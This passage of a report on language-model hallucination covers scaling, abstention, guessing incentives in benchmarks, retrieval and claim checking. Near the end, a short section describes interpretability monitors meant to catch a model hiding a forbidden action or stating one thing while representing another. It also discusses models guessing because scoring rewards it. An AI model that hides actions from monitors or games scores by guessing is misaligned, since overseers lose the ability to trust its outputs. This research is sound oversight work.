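Chakrabarti argues that the falling starting rate doesn't explain the result, because a statistical model of each claim also finds that errors become more likely later in an answer. That does show that long answers get worse as they go on, but the effect is only a little stronger in a model with eight times the parameters. On LongFact++, the estimated odds of an error multiply by about 2.7 over an answer from the 4-billion-parameter model and by about 3.1 over one from the 32-billion-parameter model.

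The same issue affects his finding that errors come in runs. In answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, the 0.6-billion model's next claim was unsupported 80% of the time after an unsupported claim and 74% of the time after a supported one. For the 8-billion model, the figures were 50% and 29%. Both rates fell, but the ratio between them rose from 1.08 to 1.71. An unsupported claim from the larger model is therefore a stronger sign that its next claim will also be unsupported, but that next claim is still more likely to be supported than the smaller model's.

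Chakrabarti's experiment on the cause is more persuasive. He compared each model's probabilities for the next token with those of a stronger model from the same family. For a candidate token x, the disagreement is:

δ(x) = ln p_model(x) − ln p_stronger(x)

The average of δ measures how far the model is from the stronger one overall. Its variance measures how unevenly they disagree, and is high when the model greatly overrates a few candidates. Where the two models diverged, Chakrabarti adjusted the probabilities to reduce the variance without changing the average. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. The method is impractical because it needs the stronger model running at every step, but the result suggests that many later errors come from how the model chooses its words and not just from missing knowledge.

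The study also found that the model's own uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within about one token. Semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much a model's alternative answers differ in meaning, gave readings about 30% lower for later unsupported claims than for the first. A check based only on the model's own uncertainty is therefore more likely to miss later errors, which is a reason to use a checker that consults outside evidence.

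These results may not carry over to the best current models, because the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters and none of the models wrote out its reasoning before answering. Also, nobody has checked a sample of the Claude model's verdicts by hand.

### Scale buys knowledge more reliably than restraint

Larger models know more, so they make fewer false statements unless they also become much more likely to guess when they don't know the answer. Increasing a model's size doesn't reliably make it abstain in those cases. Whether it abstains depends heavily on training, as the changes in the Gemini and LFM models suggest.

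The leading models in 2026 made fewer false statements because they knew more and guessed less. The most accurate model answered 40% of the original questions wrongly in March and 24% in September. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 91%, the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered this share to about 30%. Less guessing accounts for the rest of the drop. Companies don't disclose enough about these models to determine how much of the extra knowledge came from more parameters rather than better data or training methods.

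Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced wrong answers to 22% by abstaining more often, with no gain in accuracy. With its hallucination rate unchanged, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed an accuracy of about 75%, instead of 56%, to reach the same figure. That greater knowledge would also have given users many more right answers, which abstention can't do. Neither change reliably prevents a model from repeating popular misconceptions, because a model that has learned one may give it with high confidence.

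## Why models guess about rare facts

In the December results, even the most accurate model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Kalai and colleagues (2026) trace this habit to two stages of development. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it couldn't have learned, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI.

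### Using a text generator as a classifier

Plausible texts of a given kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, are either valid or errors, and "I don't know" counts as valid. We assume that every text in the training data is valid, which makes it easier for the model to avoid errors.

Now give the model a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. It has to say which are valid. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it can take this test without further training. If E is the number of possible errors, an item counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

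generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

- Generation error is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- Classification error is the share of test items it labels wrongly.
- V is the number of valid texts.
- δ is a calibration gap. It compares the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off with the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

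The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of mislabelling an item. If the model labels an error as valid, it must write that error with probability above 1/E. The same error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it counts at least twice as much in generation as in the test.

Suppose instead that the model mislabels valid texts that make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 10% of its own probability on texts below the cut-off. Each of these texts gets at most 1/E, so the valid ones together get at most V/E, and the rest of the 10% goes to errors.

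V/E is small when there are many possible wrong answers. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is about 0.5 percentage points. For a true-or-false question, the correction is so large that this bound is uninformative.

A model can escape the bound if its δ is large. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives that reply far more often than it appears in the training text, so its δ is close to 1. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts above the cut-off together would reduce the loss. A small δ is a weaker condition than the calibration of a good weather forecaster, since it concerns only one cut-off.

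The bound links writing errors to whatever makes classification hard, and a better model can remove some of those difficulties. Older language models that used only the previous two words could not determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If each ending is correct half the time, such a model must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models easily get this right, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday, because no pattern links people to their birthdays.

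### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific result. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With at least 99% probability:

generation error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The third term accounts for chance in which facts the data contain. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the corrections total about 2 percentage points, which lowers the bound to 18%. With one million examples, the bound falls to about 8%.

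The share of facts mentioned only once matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model could memorise every once-mentioned fact and still make errors on the missing ones. If a fifth of the birthday statements so far concern people mentioned only once, about a fifth of future statements will concern people not mentioned at all. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, but a calibrated model still states a date as often as the training text does, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues also construct a program that memorises every fact in its training text and guesses the rest at random. Its error rate is close to s, so the bound can't be much improved.

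In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. They then deliberately worsened the model's calibration by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as the δ term predicts.

The theorem doesn't cover every kind of made-up fact. Language models are notorious for inventing references, even though book and article references tend to appear many times in training data because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

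The result also applies only to calibrated pretrained models, not to finished products. In the 2025 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable and offer the question database with a calculator as a counterexample. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

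Post-training hasn't stopped models from guessing, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are scored. If only accuracy counts, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing can only raise its score.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply containing hallucinations. Developers choose their data, training methods and final models partly by such scores, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse.

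A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the rule given earlier for users applies to the model too, and it should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold:

t = L/(1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. An examiner can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

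School exams have long used negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, an approach they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, so one model can be the best at every penalty.

Their experiment tested whether this would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and the check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With the check, all four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. When the question stated a penalty, the check raised every model's score. The table gives scores out of 100, first without the check and then with it.

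| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to always answer | Score with L = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The gains in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because the researchers changed the method there. Abstaining was pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers. The results with penalties are a fairer test. Even when told the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models guessed too often without the check and scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

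Not telling models whether they must answer every question can distort their ranking. With no rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. When told to always answer, GPT-5-mini was ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%. It had abstained on 63% of the questions when there was no rule. Answering nearly all of them raised its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56. Only about 9% of the added answers were right, so abstaining on those questions had been sensible.

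Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a given confidence threshold, but when someone asks about a drug dose, the model also needs to recognise that the stakes are high.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

Early attempts to train one model to follow many thresholds failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely reason. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model answer each question several times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. The rewards are −1 and 0 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and −9 and 0 if it is 9. After the division, both pairs become −1 and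 +1, so the model can't learn that mistakes were penalized nine times as heavily in the second case.

He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

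The method worked much less well on rare facts. On a version of SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 percentage points on average, which was no better than the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. It abstained more often, but most of the answers it did give were wrong. He and colleagues say that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model less able to tell the questions it can answer from those it can't.

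Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and let the user decide whether to trust the answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by averaging over all possible thresholds. The model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that score and its stated confidence. If it says 80%, it gets 0.96 when right and −0.64 when wrong. The model maximizes its expected reward by answering as well as it can and reporting its true chance of being right.

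### How many parameters a fact needs

Models often get rare facts wrong even when their training data contain them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

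People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to certain questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the number of documents caused the differences in accuracy. Extending BLOOM's trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is more than five million times the size of the largest model they tested, so the estimate is better read as a sign of how slowly BLOOM improved with size than as a forecast.

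Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models store by training them on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter (one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When useless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell another twentyfold. Marking the useful text with a tag, like a website's name, reduced that loss to a factor of two.

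Later work gives figures of the same order. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that capacity grows with model size in a similar way when some facts are much more common than others, as they are in real text.

Suppose a developer wants a model to know the day and month of birth of one billion people. Each birthday is one of 365 possibilities, so it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits to store. All one billion take about 8.5 billion bits.

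| How the birthdays appear in training | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times each | 2 | 4.3 billion |
| 100 times each | 1 | 8.5 billion |
| 100 times each, among useless text | 0.05 | 170 billion |
| The same, with useful text tagged | 0.5 | 17 billion |

The estimate leaves out the names and everything else the model has to know, but a large model still has plenty of room for a billion birthdays. Repetition is harder to provide. At ten tokens per statement, showing each birthday 1,000 times would take ten trillion tokens of text about birthdays alone, and the web may mention most of these people's birthdays once or never.

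The number of parameters still matters for recalling facts, though it may matter less for reasoning. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved greatly at reasoning. Li argues that better methods can compress a skill, but that an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, has to take up space in the model.

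Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably exaggerates the link with size. This filter less easily explains why newer models showed no improvement. The finding supports spending on larger models if they need to recall facts unaided. It also suggests that Qwen 3.8 may know much less than the far larger models it nearly matched on a broad index.

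### Limited memory also makes abstention harder

A model needs memory both to store what it knows and to recognise what it doesn't. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a model that has seen every true fact and only has to distinguish these facts from a much larger number of plausible false claims. They prove that when memory is limited, the best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence and to give a fraction q of the false claims that confidence too. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

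With 5 bits per fact, q is 1/32, or about 3%. Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the model will be as confident in about 11 false claims as in the true one. Raising the threshold for answering doesn't help, because any threshold that excludes those false claims also excludes the facts. With 10 bits per fact, q falls to about 0.1%.

Guo and Li found the predicted overlap in small networks trained on random strings of letters, and in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained further on book numbers. Real book numbers have some patterns, such as publishers' prefixes, but they gave the false numbers similar prefixes, so the model still had to memorise which were real. The result is less relevant to claims that a model can judge by reasoning.

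A model can always avoid hallucinating by refusing to answer, but if its memory is too small, it must also refuse many questions whose answers it has learned. The database with a calculator does not have this problem because its memory grows with its list of questions.

Some researchers are therefore building models with more room for facts outside the main network. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a small core model with a large bank of extra parameters. The system fetches only the part of the bank that suits the current text, so each answer takes little more computation than the core alone. Training on a document mostly changes the parameters for its subject, which makes the model less likely to forget rare facts when it learns about something else. *MLP Memory* (2025) describes a separate network that is trained to imitate a search system covering all the training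 data, then connected to the language model.

These designs combine scaling with a separate memory component. They could greatly reduce the compute needed to add parameters for rare facts, but an editor still couldn't open the memory and correct a birthday, as they could in a knowledge graph.

### What size and training can each fix

Suppose someone's birthday appears in a single obituary in the training data. A larger model is more likely to have stored it, and the developer can improve the odds by repeating the obituary during training. Scaling thus reduces errors about rare facts by shrinking the set of facts the model doesn't know. The gains diminish because each further increase in scale adds facts that appear less often in the training data.

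Training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it hasn't stored the date. The model doesn't need to store more birthdays to do this, and the training can work for small models too, but the results on SimpleQA suggest that developers can't yet rely on it for rare facts. A separate component can also catch these cases, as the two-answer check does, but that requires running the model several times.

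If the obituary came out after training ended, neither a larger model nor a more cautious one can supply the date. The system has to find the obituary when the user asks. If nobody published the date, searching won't help, and the only truthful reply is "I don't know".

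## Search and fact-checking components

A search component can find information published after a model's training ended, such as an obituary, and a claim checker can compare the model's answer with it. With search, a model can correctly answer nearly all short questions that have well-documented answers. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got about half of the SimpleQA questions right from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gets 95.1% right with reasoning and web search. Roughly 3% of the test's questions are faulty.

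Longer answers are harder. They can contain dozens of claims, and a source on the right subject may not support any of them.

### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks about SimpleQA and a chatbot replies, "SimpleQA has 4,326 questions. It covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge." The chatbot correctly cites the paper that introduced the test, but the claim about time-sensitive knowledge is wrong, because SimpleQA's designers required that "reference answers should not change over time". Fan and colleagues use a similar error as an example of a hallucination.

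A claim checker first splits the reply into atomic claims, statements small enough to judge one at a time. It must replace "It" with "SimpleQA" and divide the second sentence into two claims, so that the part about diverse topics, which is true, is judged separately. Splitting can lose context. A program may define a function on one line and use it on another, and a checker given only the second line would search the web, find nothing and report the function as invented. Fan and colleagues therefore check each piece of code as a whole. For prose, their splitter extracts only claims that come with a source, so a false statement without a citation is never checked.

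The checker then searches for evidence. SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which most researchers in this area use, writes five Google queries for each claim, taking earlier results into account. Fan and colleagues built a checker that stops searching once it decides it has enough evidence, or after five searches. Either tool can miss the right page if its queries use the wrong words, as in the "MCP" example.

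Reading the results is where SAFE is weakest, because it sees only the snippets that Google displays. A snippet about SimpleQA might well mention its diverse questions and leave out the rule about answers that change. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Their own checker opens up to two web pages and one PDF per search. It then keeps about 1,500 words, using an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The usual way to compare a claim c with a passage b is:

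similarity = (c · b) / (|c| |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing, even if they contradict each other, as "SimpleQA includes time-sensitive questions" and "SimpleQA excludes time-sensitive questions" do. A high score therefore shows only that a passage is relevant, and a language model still has to check whether the passage supports the claim.

That decision requires checking whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. HalluHard classifies a claim that fails either check as a hallucination. This includes true statements with the wrong citation, so the rates below do not measure how often claims are false.

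HalluHard only measures errors. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built a system that also acts on them, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It works like this:

1. The model answers from memory, splits its answer into claims and scores its own confidence in them. If the score is high enough, the user gets the answer immediately.
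2. Otherwise, the system searches trusted sources for that subject, such as a medical database, and discards irrelevant documents.
3. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, and the system checks each claim against them.
4. If the check fails, the system tries the open web. If that fails too, it apologises and gives no answer.

The method was evaluated on 650 questions from five tests, with a larger model judging the results. Its win rate against the small model working alone was highest, at 83.7%, on questions about who held a post between two dates. The weakness of the first step is that a popular misconception will reach the user without a search if the model is confident in it.

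Haque and colleagues also found that the system often accepted false premises. If someone asks why a mayor resigned but the mayor is still in office, a search will return plenty of pages about the mayor, and the model may put together a reason from them. The researchers suggest checking whether the question has an answer before searching. In this example, though, that check depends on who holds the office, so it may require its own search.

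### A larger model or a search engine

HalluHard allows a direct comparison between a larger model and an added component. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Some of the legal questions come from an earlier study of commercial legal research tools. Half the research questions concern papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other half papers with 5 to 30. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources.

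To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three prose fields and checked up to five claims per reply. In coding, they used all 200 and looked for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. They counted any reply with at least one invention as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent.

| Model | Average | Research | Medical | Legal | Coding |
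|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 51.8 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 |

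On average, moving from Haiku to the larger Opus lowered the rate by about 20 points, and adding search to Opus lowered it by another 30. But search did not help more than the larger model in every field. For research papers, the larger model lowered the rate by 9 points and search lowered it by another 54. For legal cases, the reductions were 22 points from the larger model and 12 from search. In coding, the larger model lowered the rate by 37 points, while search raised it from 25.7% to 29.0%.

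By contrast, search halved the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in coding but raised it slightly in law, where turning on reasoning had helped much more. Neither increase is large enough to show that search does harm. With 600 coding replies in each condition, chance could produce a gap of about five points. The results do show that adding search to a strong model sometimes brings no measurable benefit.

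One plausible explanation is that search helps most when the answer is in one obscure document. For example, answering a question about a paper with ten citations depends on finding that paper. Many of the legal questions resemble bar exam problems, which test doctrines that textbooks and websites explain repeatedly, so a larger model is more likely to have learned those doctrines.

The results don't include a small model with search, which would be the most useful comparison for a buyer. If Haiku with search matched Opus without it, the cheaper system would be the better buy for many uses. Opus may differ from Haiku in training as well as size.

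On legal questions, more computation at answer time helped GPT-5.2 but made little difference for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported claims was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. At high effort, Opus cited about 1,070 different sources instead of about 730, so a reader would have more claims to check, and nearly the same share of them would be unsupported.

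The models also repeated their own mistakes. In fields that needed citations, hallucination rates rose over the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. So a checker that removes a bad reference immediately also protects later answers. In coding, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn, probably because the questions became narrower.

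These are difficult questions, and an everyday user would see far fewer errors. An OpenAI chart shows error rates of 0.6% to 5.7% for five of its 2025 reasoning models, with browsing on, across three sets of long-form questions about better-documented subjects. Even so, a 30% failure rate per claim is high for anyone relying on a detailed answer about medicine or law. If failures were independent, there would be only about a 17% chance that every claim in a reply with five cited claims was supported.

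### Real references, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim. For research questions, their figures can be used to divide the claims into three groups: those with a wrong reference, those that cite a real source that doesn't support them, and those that are supported. The second group is all failed claims minus those with a wrong reference.

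| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 the share of claims that cite a real paper and misreport it barely changed. Some claims that would otherwise have had an invented reference probably ended up in this group. These errors are harder for a reader to notice because the link works and the title fits.

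The difference follows from how search works. A results page displays titles, authors and dates, so a model can copy a correct reference without opening anything, but to get the content right it has to open the paper and find the passage. The models in the test couldn't open PDF files directly from search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Fan and colleagues also suggest that models learn titles and function names better in the first place, because these appear all over the web, whereas the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text.

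Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. This seems to be part of why Claude did better, perhaps because encyclopedia articles are easy to open and plainly written. A specialist might still prefer a reference to the original paper.

Fan and colleagues expect that more computation and proper reading of full documents will reduce unsupported claims. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

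They also tested models on 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models were more likely to guess rather than abstain when the item was real but obscure than when it didn't exist. They may have seen just enough about the real items to attempt an answer. A system that searches only when the model is unsure, such as the one by Haque and colleagues, may therefore skip the search on the questions where it is most needed.

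### Keeping to the document

Newer models have improved at the simpler task of admitting that a document doesn't contain the answer, but they still differ widely. In August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested this with 204 questions about figures missing from very long documents. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, avoided inventing evidence every time, compared with 98.1% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

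Instructions also affect how often models make up facts. In September, Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* described a test by an online marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another. The marketplace asked 16 models to extract facts from web pages that lacked them but contained a plausible substitute, such as an old price but no current one. The models filled in the missing fact 70.7% of the time, but 20.2% of the time when told to leave absent fields empty and not to guess.

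The same test included three commercial services that specialise in extracting data from web pages. Given the stricter instructions, they invented 7 of 31, 16 of 36 and 24 of 36 missing facts. The two best general models, each reading the plain text of the page, invented one. This was a single run on a few dozen pages, and the services may be good at other things, such as reading pages that block automated visitors. But a buyer can't assume that a specialised component is more accurate than a general model.

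### How accurate claim checkers are

Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check about 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often each automatic checker agreed with the postgraduates' joint verdict.

| Comparison | Reference is correct | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
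| HalluHard's checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Automatic checkers are thus about as good as people at confirming that a reference exists, and somewhat worse at deciding whether it supports a claim. HalluHard's checker cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. It beat SAFE on content by only about seven claims out of 120, so a larger sample could change the size of the gap. All the claims came from research questions, so the checker may do better or worse on law and medicine.

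Agreement with people is also an incomplete measure of how useful a checker is. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are properly supported and two checkers each get 12 wrong, so both agree with people 88% of the time. The first accepts 12 of the 30 unsupported claims, so its false-acceptance rate is 40%, and about 15% of the claims it accepts are unsupported. The second rejects 12 supported claims, but only it would be safe to rely on, because every claim it accepts is supported.

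The checker in HalluHard is GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the research and medical questions. Kim and colleagues found that models overrate answers from models made by the same company because they share mistakes. HalluHard's checker reads documents instead of relying on memory, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it when a passage is ambiguous.

Checking every claim in this way is expensive, so researchers have long tried to use small models. An early one, FactCC, labelled each sentence of a summary as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. MiniCheck, which Tang and colleagues released in 2024, was a large advance. Haque and colleagues describe it as matching GPT-4's performance at a 400th of the cost. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write examples with realistic, hard-to-spot errors, then trained MiniCheck to detect them.

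MiniCheck is good evidence that checking a claim against a document can require a much smaller model than writing the answer. But it relied on a large general model for its training examples, so it is partly a product of scaling. It also covers only one step of the pipeline, because another component has to find the right document first.

### Detectors that need no outside source

Some detectors look for signs of error in the model itself. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used a measure called semantic entropy to detect made-up answers, which tend to vary. The model answers the same question several times, and the detector groups answers that mean the same thing. If p_m is the share of answers with meaning m, then:

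semantic entropy = −Σ p_m ln p_m

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a town was founded. "1843", "In 1843" and "The town dates from 1843" have the same meaning, so they count as the same answer. Measuring variation in the words alone would wrongly treat them as uncertainty. If all ten answers give the same year, the entropy is 0. If six give one year, three give another and one gives a third, the entropy is about 0.90. If all ten give different years, it is 2.30.

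The method needs no labelled examples or search, but the model must answer each question several times. It detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, arbitrary errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. Like other consistency checks, it misses an error that the model makes every time. Chakrabarti found that the readings drop after the first unsupported claim in a long answer, which is a further reason not to rely on the method for long answers.

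The self-verification training of Altinisik and colleagues, described earlier, builds a similar check into the model. It worked less well for some models than for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it cut wrong answers from 14.8% to 10.1% of all questions and right answers from 79.9% to 75.0%, so the model lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. A simpler method, which trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong, did worse, and Llama lost nearly two right answers for each error it avoided.

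Other researchers try to read the model's internal activity as it works. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns the activity in a middle layer of the network into words for the concepts it represents. It uses Jacobians, which are tables showing how a small change at one point in a calculation affects a later point, and averages them over many positions in a text. Some positions are so noisy that they distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into groups, fits a separate table to each and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. This version recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

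Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explains why such tools have become more urgent in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He wants to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

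Tools that read a model's internal activity are mainly meant to catch unwanted behaviour, such as a model hiding a forbidden action, rather than factual mistakes. They could show that a system is dishonest in the sense used by Evans and colleagues, meaning that it states one thing while representing another. They might also reveal when a model is guessing. But when a model repeats a false date it has learned, its statement matches what it represents internally, so only outside evidence can correct the error.

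### When online sources are wrong, missing or new

Outside evidence can be wrong. If 60% of the web pages about a town give the wrong founding year, a search will probably return several of them, and a claim checker will correctly report that they support the model's wrong answer. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat such errors as a separate problem, so HalluHard's rates exclude false claims that a model copied accurately from an inaccurate page.

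In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, including some about wars and the royal family (Full Fact, 2026). Several models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles on the claims.

The two results point to different faults. Before anyone has published a correction, a search may find only copies of the false claim, and the best a system can do is report that it found no reliable confirmation. Once a correction is available, the fault is in the pipeline. The system may not have searched, the search engine may have ranked the copies above the correction, or the model may have read the correction but failed to use it. Improving the general model would help mainly with deciding when to search and with using the correction once it is found.

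Chatbots did better in a longer study, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff scored by hand the replies to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions.

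The errors were mostly about time and place. Chatbots sometimes gave an old figure or policy as the current one, which matters when someone is checking what they are entitled to. They also presented rules from one part of the UK as UK-wide. A claim checker could easily miss both kinds of error, because an official page from two years ago supports the old figure, and a page about voting in England supports most of a sentence about voting in Britain. To catch them, the checker has to compare the date and scope of the source with those of the question.

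A chatbot with web search can give different answers from one day to the next because websites, search rankings and the model can all change. A developer who tests a calculator once can expect the same results next month. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year. Developers who buy a search component would likewise need to keep testing it and have people keep the reference answers up to date.

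## Specialised models compared with general ones

The specialised data-extraction services did worse than the best general models, but Belova and colleagues expect models trained deeply in one field to reason better in that field than a general model can. Companies make much the same promise when they sell medical, legal and financial systems.

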